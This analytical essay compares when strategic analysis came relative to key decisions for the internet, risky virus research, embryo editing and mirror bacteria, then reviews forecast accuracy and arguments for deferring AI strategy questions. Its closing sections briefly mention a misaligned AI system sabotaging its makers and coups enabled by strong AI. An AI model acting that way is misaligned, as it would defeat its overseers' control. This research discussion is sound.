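Until the 1990s the National Science Foundation (NSF) owned the main American long-distance network, or backbone, and reserved it for research and education. Cerf told The Register (2005) that by 1988 he was convinced the internet should serve the public, and started seeking permission to carry commercial traffic. A commercial email service connected in 1989, and Congress allowed business traffic on the backbone in 1992. The NSF closed the backbone in April 1995 and left private carriers to carry the traffic.

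In March 1990, five years before the NSF ended the government's role, a workshop at Harvard discussed how to do so. The participants were mostly concerned with prices, fair competition and subsidies for universities. They had little reason to ask how commerce would affect politics or friendship, because the web did not yet exist. The government gave up a source of influence, since the owner of a backbone can set conditions for using it. But commercial carriers were already exchanging traffic without the NSF by 1991, so keeping the backbone public might not have preserved that influence for long.

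Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act followed in February 1996. The previous year, a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards, which meant that a service was safer if it removed nothing. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wanted companies to be able to remove offensive material without taking on that risk. Under their amendment, the law does not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users write. In 1997 an appeals court read this broadly enough to protect services even when they knew a message was defamatory.

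Facebook opened eight years after Section 230 passed, and Twitter opened two years after that. Both could publish what millions of strangers wrote without checking it first, and by the time critics wanted to change the law, a large industry depended on it. Defenders reply that without the law, small websites could not afford to host comments at all. Section 230 also contributed less to the spread of false information than critics sometimes suggest, because the American constitution protects most false political statements, so there would usually have been no grounds to sue even without it.

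### Who could have analysed the effects?

The Office of Technology Assessment, which analyzed technology for Congress, published *Critical Connections* in 1990, a study of how new communications technology might affect business, politics, culture and individuals. Congress closed the office in September 1995, five months before Section 230 became law.

By 1990, a team of psychologists, economists and lawyers could also have learned from existing networks that anonymity encourages abuse and that moderation takes a great deal of work. France had more than six million Minitel terminals by the early 1990s. These were small screens on the telephone network that people used for shopping and anonymous chat, much of it sexual. On Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups, people had been quarrelling, spreading hoaxes and volunteering as moderators since 1980.

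They probably could not have foreseen feeds ranked by software to hold people's attention, because those depended on later advertising businesses and enormous amounts of data. Collingridge's explanation fits that part of the problem well. With harassment and moderation, the general capacity existed, but hardly anyone paid to use it.

### The four dates

The internet is harder to date than a bomb test or a Moon landing. TCP/IP became compulsory on one network in January 1983, but people could still have replaced it then with moderate effort. Replacing it became harder with every computer that joined, and was hopeless by about 1995. It is therefore safer to treat lock-in as a period and to check whether strategic thinking came before its start and before its end. For security, the choice hardly changes the answer, because the task force of 1967 came long before 1983 or 1995. For social effects,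 it can reverse the answer, because organised research began around 2000, after Section 230 but about nine years before Facebook began ranking posts by popularity.

| Key decision | First warning | Start of organised analysis | Lead or lag | First action on the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: first ARPANET link, October 1969 | 1964 | October 1967 | Lead of 2 years | 1973, for military traffic |
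| Security: TCP/IP becomes compulsory, January 1983 | 1964 | October 1967 | Lead of about 15 years | 1973 for military traffic; the 1990s for the public internet |
| Society: public backbone closes, April 1995 | 1984 | About 2000 | Lag of about 5 years | 2017, in Germany |
| Society: Section 230, February 1996 | 1984 | About 2000 | Lag of about 4 years | 2017, in Germany |

The task force studied shared computers, not the protocols that joined networks. If security analysis is instead dated from Steven Bellovin's 1989 paper on weaknesses in TCP/IP itself, it lagged by six years rather than leading by 15.

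For the internet's social effects, the table dates organised analysis from the Pew Research Center's internet project, which began publishing in 2000, and the Oxford Internet Institute, founded in 2001. Starting instead with *Critical Connections* would turn both lags into leads of five or six years, though it was written before the web. The action listed for 2017 is a German law requiring large social networks to remove plainly illegal posts quickly. The justice minister proposed it after a monitoring study found that the networks often failed to do so.

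## Biology since 2001: does experience bring analysis forward?

The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had almost no precedent to learn from. Their successors could learn from Asilomar, the rules that followed it and several people who had helped write those rules. If experience makes a field think sooner, its later decisions should have longer lead times than Asilomar's ten months. This section checks that against research that makes viruses more dangerous, the editing of human embryos and the idea of building "mirror" bacteria.

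### More dangerous viruses

Early in 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus far deadlier, even to vaccinated animals. That autumn someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. A National Academies committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, then studied how people might misuse published biology. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review in advance and proposed a national advisory board. The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity the same year.

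The board could advise but not stop anything. One early case was the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, which officials brought to it in 2005, when the work was finished and about to be published. In 2007 the board proposed a system for reviewing risky experiments in advance, but the government had still not adopted one in 2011. By then Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The NIH had helped pay for both projects, although making a virus spread more easily was on Fink's list.

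In December 2011 the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which lasted a year. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board reversed its position and voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve to six for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full. Supporters thought the results would help people recognise dangerous strains in the wild. The experiments had already been done, so the dispute was about publication. The first American policy for reviewing such research in advance also dates from March 2012, eight years after the Fink report.

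In October 2014, prompted by accidents at federal laboratories that year, the government stopped funding experiments that might make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, spread more easily or cause worse disease. It also commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. In December, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published their own estimate. Using records, they estimated that a single high-containment laboratory would have about two accidental infections per thousand years of work. If each infection had a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, the chance that a laboratory doing this work would cause one in a given year was between 1 in 10,000 and roughly 1 in 1,000. For ten such laboratories working for ten years, the chance would be between 1 and 10 per cent.

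Fouchier replied that these figures ignored the precautions in his laboratory. He calculated a far lower risk, with an accident there spreading to other people less than once in 33 billion years. The chance of such an accident mattered most, but nobody could measure it, just as nobody could measure the chance of microbes growing on Mars.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing proposals case by case. It reviewed only a handful in the following years. After the covid pandemic and the dispute over whether the virus had come from a laboratory, the White House issued a broader policy in May 2024 that was due to take effect a year later but never did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities had prepared for the policy to start on 6 May 2025, but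 on 5 May President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

They missed that deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared in July. It bans federal funding for research likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more harmful or more transmissible, if serious harm to society could follow. A single independent body must review proposals that might fall under the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

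Work done only on computers is mostly exempt. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it to that research would require a new law. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 continues until both the guidance and the review system are in place. In September, the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the suspension covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

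In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House had promised rules that would discourage subjective interpretation. The new policy replaces a list of microbes with a general test of risk, which leaves much to judgement. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter control for years, told journalists in an account carried by 虎嗅网 that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict.

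Its seven outcomes are nearly the same as those in the 2012 policy, which drew on Fink's list. So the analysis has changed little since 2004. Governments have spent most of the time since deciding who must apply it, and have usually acted after a shock.

### The embryo consensus that did not bind

In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues described CRISPR, a cheap and accurate tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. If doctors edit an early embryo with it and a child is born, that child's descendants can inherit the change. In January 2015 Doudna gathered a small group in Napa, California, to discuss this. The group included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had experience from helping to organise Asilomar. In March the group published a statement strongly discouraging anyone from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A month later a Chinese team reported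 editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

In December the American and Chinese academies of science and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington, with Baltimore as chairman. The organisers supported laboratory research, but concluded that "it would be irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate.

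Three years later, in November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors already had safer ways of preventing infection. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

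He Jiankui knew about the consensus. He had attended a meeting in Berkeley on the ethics of gene editing in 2017, and he published ethical principles of his own. So the analysis reached the person who made the decision, but he went ahead anyway.

The wording of the summit's statement was part of the problem, because it set conditions but nobody had the job of deciding whether an experiment met them. In 2017 a National Academies report went further and described strict circumstances in which a trial might be acceptable. He Jiankui cited that report in his defence. Chinese guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003, but they carried no real penalty. Investigators in Guangdong found that he had forged his ethics approval. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, and some tried to talk him out of them. None spoke out publicly, and there was no obvious authority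 to which they could report him.

Everyone seems to have obeyed the moratorium of 1974, which suggests that scientists can restrain themselves. At that time only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and most relied on the same funders. Even a wide consensus has little effect on someone who expects to become famous by breaking it, and by 2018 a small team with private money and access to a fertility clinic could act alone.

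Legal bans worked better where they existed. In December 2015 Congress barred American regulators from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it has renewed the ban since. China made the practice a crime in 2021, after babies had been born there from edited embryos.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules in the opposite forms. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, but chemists might eventually build one.

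The first warning about mirror organisms came in 1992, just after chemists had made a mirror-image protein, when others at Purdue University pointed out in *Science* that such organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Hardly anyone followed this up for the next 25 years. In February 2019, 44 years after Asilomar, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation. They settled on mirror bacteria and missed the main hazard. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, told Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. The foundation then awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, according to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, and public funders in China and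 Europe supported related work.

The analysis came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a funder that had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, began in 2019 to support Kevin Esvelt's work at MIT on biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt had already urged caution about his own technology for spreading engineered genes through wild populations. In February 2022 he described his worries about mirror life over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had sat on the advisory board during the flu dispute. Relman hoped that ecologists and immunologists would find a mistake in Esvelt's reasoning, but none did. By late 2023 this had become an organised attempt to disprove the worries. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, took part and changed her mind.

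The result was *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which 38 scientists published that December with a 299-page technical report. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The paper argued that mirror bacteria might escape both, infect a wide range of species and spread with few natural enemies. Deliberately weakening the bacteria would not be enough, since someone could later undo the weakness. Treatments might protect some people and crops, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. Drug-makers have uses for mirror molecules but can make them without mirror bacteria.

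Most of the authors had begun as sceptics, and they called their analysis uncertain. They recommended that nobody build a mirror organism without strong evidence that it would be safe, but that work on individual mirror molecules continue. They thought the ability to build a mirror organism was at least a decade away.

Researchers responded quickly. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 people signed a statement against mirror life at the Asilomar anniversary meeting that February. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, refused to fund such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main research funder did less, adding mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse.

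In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 included mirror life in the funding ban. That month, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no known project to create it. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect it.

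This activity is less independent than it looks. Some of the scientists founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to pursue the issue, with funders including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The fund requested the National Academies' workshop on the subject and provides the secretariat for a policy group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

### Was the warning too early?

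Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, thinks the alarm is premature. Zhu (2025) reported that his group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment about 470 amino acids long. The group has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, and is still years from finishing. Nobody has assembled even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Zhu argued that the first such cell should serve as a checkpoint. A mirror version would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to make rules and would know more by then.

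Others doubt the danger itself. Some sugar chains on ordinary microbes already occur in both mirror-image forms, and immune systems recognise them, so a mirror bacterium might be easier to detect than the warning suggests. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. A commentator at Science Media Centre Spain was reminded of Jon Beckwith, who in 1969 announced the first isolation of a gene and warned about genetic manipulation at the same time, like a fireman who starts fires. That comparison is a little unfair to people such as Adamala, who gave up her own project.

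Zhu's checkpoint is a form of deferral, and a better one than the Moon Agreement's plan for mining, because it names the event that should end the wait. Its weakness is that it might miss mirror life created by another route. Adamala and colleagues consider it plausible that someone could convert an ordinary bacterium step by step, without building a cell from parts. Zhu sees too little evidence for this. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) found few reliable early signs of any kind, so they gave little credit to policies that adapt as the science develops. The checkpoint would also have to leave enough time to act. After the Fink report, the American government took eight years to write its first rules on risky experiments, and a treaty could easily take longer.

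The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Zhu thinks a ban on creating dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial. They mainly disagree about whether to stop at the mirror ribosome, as Adamala would and Zhu would not. A mirror ribosome could speed up drug discovery, but it would also remove a large obstacle to building a mirror cell.

Commercial interest also begins there, which helps to explain why the rest was so easy to agree on. Only a few laboratories had ever aimed at mirror bacteria, and no company depended on them. By contrast, flu researchers had careers and grants at stake and believed their experiments would save lives, and fertility clinics had paying customers. It also helped that mirror cells were still a long way off, because researchers could see which steps remained and could give up the goal without giving up their current work. Even so, having that much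 time did not by itself lead to any analysis between 1992 and 2019. The analysis also required a funder that was looking for catastrophic risks and a few people who had worried about dangerous biology before.

Nobody has yet tested the agreement. The consensus on embryos also looked solid in 2016, when few people were both able and willing to defy it.

### The four dates

| Key decision | First warning | Start of organised analysis | Lead or lag | First action on the analysis |
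|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu viruses that spread between ferrets, by 2011 | 2001 | By 2004 | Lead of about 7 years | March 2012, after the experiments |
| First births from edited embryos, 2018 | By 1969 | January 2015, for CRISPR | Lead of nearly 4 years | December 2015 in the United States; 2021 in China |
| First mirror bacterium, not expected before about 2034 | 1992 | Late 2023 | Expected lead of at least 10 years | 2025, when funders began to refuse money |

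All three leads are longer than Asilomar's ten months, but the one for mirror life is a forecast, and faster progress in building cells would shorten it. If the key decision was instead the public funding of mirror cells in 2019, organised analysis was about four years late. For embryos, the lead is almost half a century if we count from the ethicists who took up genetics around 1970.

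## What comparisons across technologies add

Biologists who remembered Asilomar were quicker to think about later dangers, but one field's history cannot show whether that is normal. Other researchers have compared several technologies, or checked large numbers of old predictions against what happened. Their work helps show how quickly people act once they understand a danger, and how well they can predict one far in advance.

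### From diagnosis to remedy

In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), Allen and Chan looked for lessons for AI in how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, computer-network and biological technology. They judged the government's record against three goals, which Hatz lists as preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful use and limiting catastrophic risk. These goals can conflict, since a government that builds weapons quickly to stay ahead of its rivals may preserve its lead but do badly at limiting catastrophic risk.

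Allen and Chan worried about how long it took to act on a catastrophic risk after someone had identified it. Safety measures for nuclear weapons often took a decade or more to follow. Their comparison covers only one country, and its aerospace case is mainly about aircraft, so it adds little on satellites or debris.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as a remedy. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe four years after RAND recommended them, and rocket makers began burning off leftover fuel within a few years of the first full model of orbital debris. Neither delay looks long if a first step counts as the remedy. But the American rule requiring dead satellites to leave low orbit within five years took effect 46 years after that model, and public-key cryptography took four decades to reach most web pages.

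Faster thinking helps less when the remedy is slow. Suppose analysts need five years to understand a danger and a government then needs ten to deal with it. If the analysts become ten times faster, the whole process takes ten and a half years instead of fifteen. Better tools might also shorten the second stage when the remedy is an engineering task, such as designing a safer weapon. They would probably help less when the delay comes from budgets, rivalry between armed services or the need for other countries to agree.

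### Nuclear history as a guide to AI

Many AI researchers draw on nuclear history in particular. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that uses this history to make recommendations for AI, and reviewed 43 pieces. They cover the early control of a new technology, rivalry between great powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. Nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, built by governments, while AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies lead its development. After Hiroshima, everyone had the same picture of the danger from nuclear weapons, but people still disagree about what the danger from AI is.

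Inspection is also harder for AI, because software is easier to hide than a uranium plant. Hatz reports a partial answer from Mauricio Baker, who argued that inspectors could manage by focusing on computer chips. However, chips give off no radiation, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can copy them, a problem nuclear inspectors never faced.

In reply to the critics, Hatz argues that most of these authors do not need the two technologies to be very similar. Some borrow concepts, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction to propose that rival powers deter one another from seizing control of superintelligence by threatening the computing facilities it would need. Others study failures, such as the Baruch Plan, to learn what a rival is likely to reject. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss,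 because between 1944 and 1951 powerful people seriously considered plans that would normally have seemed naive.

This is a reasonable defence, but the review cannot show how often the comparison is useful. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendation for AI, and a scholar who concluded that nuclear history held no lessons for AI would probably have made none. Evidence that governments once discussed international control also does not show that it could work.

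Ord's study of the Manhattan Project bears most directly on deferral. Soviet spies got through the project's security, and Ord expected the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos. Rival teams would then be close behind, and the leading team would have very little time for safety research. Ord therefore concluded that researchers should not leave AI safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI. This argument concerns technical work more than strategy, but the shortage of time would affect both.

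Zaidi and Dafoe warned that the early nuclear age is a single case with a possibly biased historical record. Hatz adds a difficulty specific to AI, which is that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change as AI develops, faster than scholars can study it. Early studies mostly looked at the 1940s, while more recent ones look at treaties, inspectors and regulators from later decades.

### How often long-range forecasts come true

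Historians who work backwards from a disaster will nearly always find that somebody predicted it. They can learn how good early foresight usually is only by starting from the predictions.

The best-known set of forecasts comes from Herman Kahn, who had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel judge them. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for a prediction that left them wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 per cent of the forecasts averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

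The experts gave their best ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, but no more than half were right in any other field. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, had already noticed the same pattern in the forecasts of Kahn and Wiener, who greatly overestimated change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life, but not in electronics.

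Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considers more charitable readings of that remark, but finds Kahn and Wiener overconfident under all of them.

Muehlhauser's employer, Open Philanthropy, then paid for a much larger check. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined 761 assessable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead. He could establish what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30 per cent of the predicted waiting time, so a 1967 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between about 1990 and 2010. By this test, 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37 per cent) succeeded, as did 12 of the 32 forecasts that Mullins checked from Kahn and Wiener's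 book.

Mullins's test could show only that a forecasting method was worse than uninformed guessing, not that it was better. It therefore does not support her summary's conclusion that every method beat guessing, which by her calculation would succeed 21 per cent of the time. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded just 17 per cent of the time, while those that extended measured trends succeeded about 49 per cent of the time. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND study. At the time, RAND was developing the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires and see summaries of one another's opinions in between (National Academies, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010).

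Other studies give very different figures. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that accuracy depended on the forecasting method and time horizon. Only 14 per cent of the forecasts it examined for eleven years or more ahead succeeded. Mullins, who co-wrote the paper, found no such decline in the later study.

At the other extreme, 81 military forecasts for 2020 scored an average of 0.76 out of 1 in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The standard was more generous, because the ten senior Army scientists who scored the forecasts gave partial credit and counted a technology as available if a tested version existed anywhere in the world. They also judged the forecasts two years before they fell due.

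| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Good average rating from eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the predicted wait | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Tested version, sale or trial use anywhere | Average score of 0.76 |
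| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the predicted wait | 37% |

Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues all found that forecasts about information technology did better than most others. Albright suggested that computing had steady trends in cost and performance that forecasters could already see in 1967.

The effects of computers on society were probably harder to foresee than the technology itself. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists in a subject did no better than anyone else. Strategic thinking is mostly about effects, so the hit rates in the table probably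 overstate its accuracy. For example, engineers described the internet's security flaws decades before anyone described what social media would do to politics.

None of these studies measures how often people fail to predict something important. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that nobody forecast, and they consider such misses as serious as false predictions.

Muehlhauser eventually became doubtful about judging old forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that they are often too vague to assess. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean many things. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and few had reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser also found the comparisons with random guessing unconvincing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided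 several of these problems by asking political experts questions with fixed answers, but most of the long-term forecasts in the results Tetlock published in 2005 covered only three to five years.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, but many serious long-range predictions do seem to fail. If 40 per cent of warnings were sound, an official who acted on all of them would be wrong three times out of five, but ignoring them all would mean missing every real danger. This supports spending a little on early analysis to sort the warnings, rather than acting drastically on the first one.

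### Cases that history leaves out

Forecasting studies count failures, and AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) describes an attempt to do the same for efforts to prevent disasters. AI Impacts looked for cases where people had acted at least fifteen years before an unfamiliar danger was expected, while most eminent scientists were unconcerned. The danger also had to be complicated to predict, and the remedy had to be useful for little else and offer few chances to learn from mistakes. AI Impacts asked whether such efforts are rare or usually fail, because only frequent failure would be a reason for pessimism about AI safety.

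The four examples on the page cannot settle the question because they all concern one danger, nuclear weapons. Szilard was involved in three of them, and the fourth is H. G. Wells's novel.

Early analysis of dangers that never arrived is harder to find, because people have little reason to remember it. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might spread out of control and destroy living things. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded that year, published safety guidelines for such technology in 2000, but nobody has built the machines. Well-known histories also include some needless precautions, such as the quarantine of astronauts returning from the Moon, which turned out to be lifeless. These precautions may still have been reasonable, since the people who took them could not know the outcome.

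Historians of dangerous technologies also tend to overlook cancelled projects. In 1958 American officials proposed Project Chariot, a plan to dig a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosives. The Atomic Energy Commission paid biologists to study the area first. Some warned that fallout would build up in lichen and pass to the caribou that ate it, then to the people who hunted the caribou. Local people objected, and the commission shelved the plan in 1962.

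Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, before one had flown. In 1964, the government had produced more than a thousand sonic booms over Oklahoma City to see whether people would put up with them. After the cancellation, government scientists spent several years studying how a large fleet of such aircraft would affect the upper atmosphere. Almost none of that fleet was built. Analysis was only one reason the harbour and the airliner were cancelled. The harbour also had little commercial purpose, and the airliner was very expensive.

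Project Chariot also complicates the forecasting scores. Nuclear excavation was on Kahn and Wiener's list, and Albright's panel rated it among the worst predictions. But nuclear excavation failed partly because people had studied its consequences and objected. If people act on a forecast and prevent what it predicted, a scorer will still count the forecast as wrong.

Leaving out technologies that led to no serious trouble could make late analysis look much more common than it was. Suppose analysts studied 50 technologies in time and another 50 too late, and serious trouble followed in 5 of the first group and 20 of the second. A historian who wrote only about the 25 troubled cases would find that analysis had come late in 80 per cent of them, although it came late for only half of all 100 technologies.

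Hindsight also distorts the record. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People he had told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people he had told nothing. In a further experiment, they did much the same even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome. The National Academies cite Pearl Harbor as an event that seems avoidable afterwards, when it is "immediately obvious" that useful data were available. A researcher who knows about Hiroshima may similarly find Szilard's patent more persuasive than a careful reader could have in 1934.

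### What a fair sample would need

A fairer study would begin with technologies that people considered important at the time, whatever became of them. Kahn and Wiener's list would be a useful start, because it includes successes, failures and at least one technology that critics helped to stop. But it covers only what two American futurists imagined and found interesting, so researchers would also need other lists from the same period, preferably from other countries.

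The researchers would then have to search equally hard for early analysis of every technology on the list. One team could choose the key decisions without knowing when analysis began, and another could date the analysis without knowing which decisions the first team had chosen. This separation might work quite well for obscure technologies, but both teams would already know how the internet turned out. If a technology never arrived, there may be no key decision against which to measure how early or late the analysis came, but the researchers should still record whether anyone studied the technology and whether the study helped to stop it.

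Researchers would also need roughly 100 independently chosen technologies to estimate how often analysis comes late to within about ten percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence. To estimate it to within twenty points, they would need about 24. Nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and the internet are only four, and they are not independent, since RAND worked on three of them and several scientists who had worked on one later advised on another.

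## The argument for leaving AI questions to later reasoners

If most long-range forecasts fail, people who start early on a distant danger will often work on the wrong thing. Ord called this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), and gave it as a reason to delay work on existential risks, which are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. He imagined a researcher who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the largest danger, that she had studied the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway. If she had waited, she would have known better what to work on.

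Other kinds of work gain from an early start. One is course setting, which means checking whether an effort is going in the right direction and correcting it if it isn't. Training and recruiting also bring benefits for longer if they begin sooner, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in stages, just as a skyscraper has to be built one storey at a time. He was least sure about this reason, because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

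He guessed that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while recruiting or course setting might be worth ten times as much. These guesses assumed a long wait. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading researchers it was 2050. But people looking far ahead can misjudge when a development will arrive as well as what form it will take. Anyone who relied on those dates to put off specialist work until the 2030s may start too late.

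### Waiting for AI help

In the 2014 version of the argument, the later reasoners were people who would know more. In *Which questions can't we punt?* (February 2026), Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar expect AI systems to do much of the reasoning. They start from the premise, which hardly anyone disputes, that AI strategy has more open questions than today's researchers have time for.

Their second premise is that AI, together with more human attention, will eventually give people far more capacity for strategy research. They define the early period of the AI transition as ending a month or two after that capacity reaches 100 times today's, to leave a little time for the new capacity to produce results. Their "eyeballed" guess is five years, with a range from 1.5 to 15, which puts the end of the period between mid-2027 and early 2041. Capacity would have to double about every nine months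 to grow a hundredfold in five years. For 1.5 years, it would have to double in less than three months, and for 15, in a little over two years.

The definition does not separate general capacity from applied analysis. The argument holds only if applied analysis grows a hundredfold, because an unused ability to answer a question does not make today's answers redundant.

The third premise, continuity, is that small transformations tend to happen before the corresponding large ones, so people would have fairly capable AI advisers before they had to deal with superintelligence. The paper makes an exception for a very sudden jump and admits that nobody knows the order in which AI abilities will arrive. If strategy research is one of the later ones, a lot could happen before then, and people would have to handle it with roughly the capacity they have now.

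### What to postpone and what to keep

The authors propose that researchers should assume by default that a question about the later stages of AI can wait, and take it up only if they have a definite reason to think it is timely. The table gives some of their examples. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

| Area | Leave for later | Study now |
|---|---|---|
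| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker systems that could lead on to the next set of rules |
| Safety | Aligning a superintelligence that arrives in a world much like today's | Dangers from earlier systems, and which kinds of system companies end up building |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term concentration of power, and early precedents that affect later coups |
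| Space | How to share out galaxies and enforce the division | Basic concepts and a little scoping |
| Deals with AI systems | Which goals would lead a misaligned system to accept a deal instead of sabotaging its makers | Whether systems able to make deals will arrive before anyone wants to make one |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond in detail to what systems report about themselves | Provisional protections, and decisions that may prove hard to reverse |

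They would also keep work on basic concepts, such as which AI systems people should regard as entities and which as tools, even though this work looks the most deferrable because few decisions depend on it directly. AI might learn to do research with existing concepts well before it can devise better ones. If so, people who improve the concepts now will make much of AI's later research more useful.

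For the longer term, the authors would study what might happen until the world economy has grown about a hundredfold. They doubt that anyone can reason backwards reliably from anything later.

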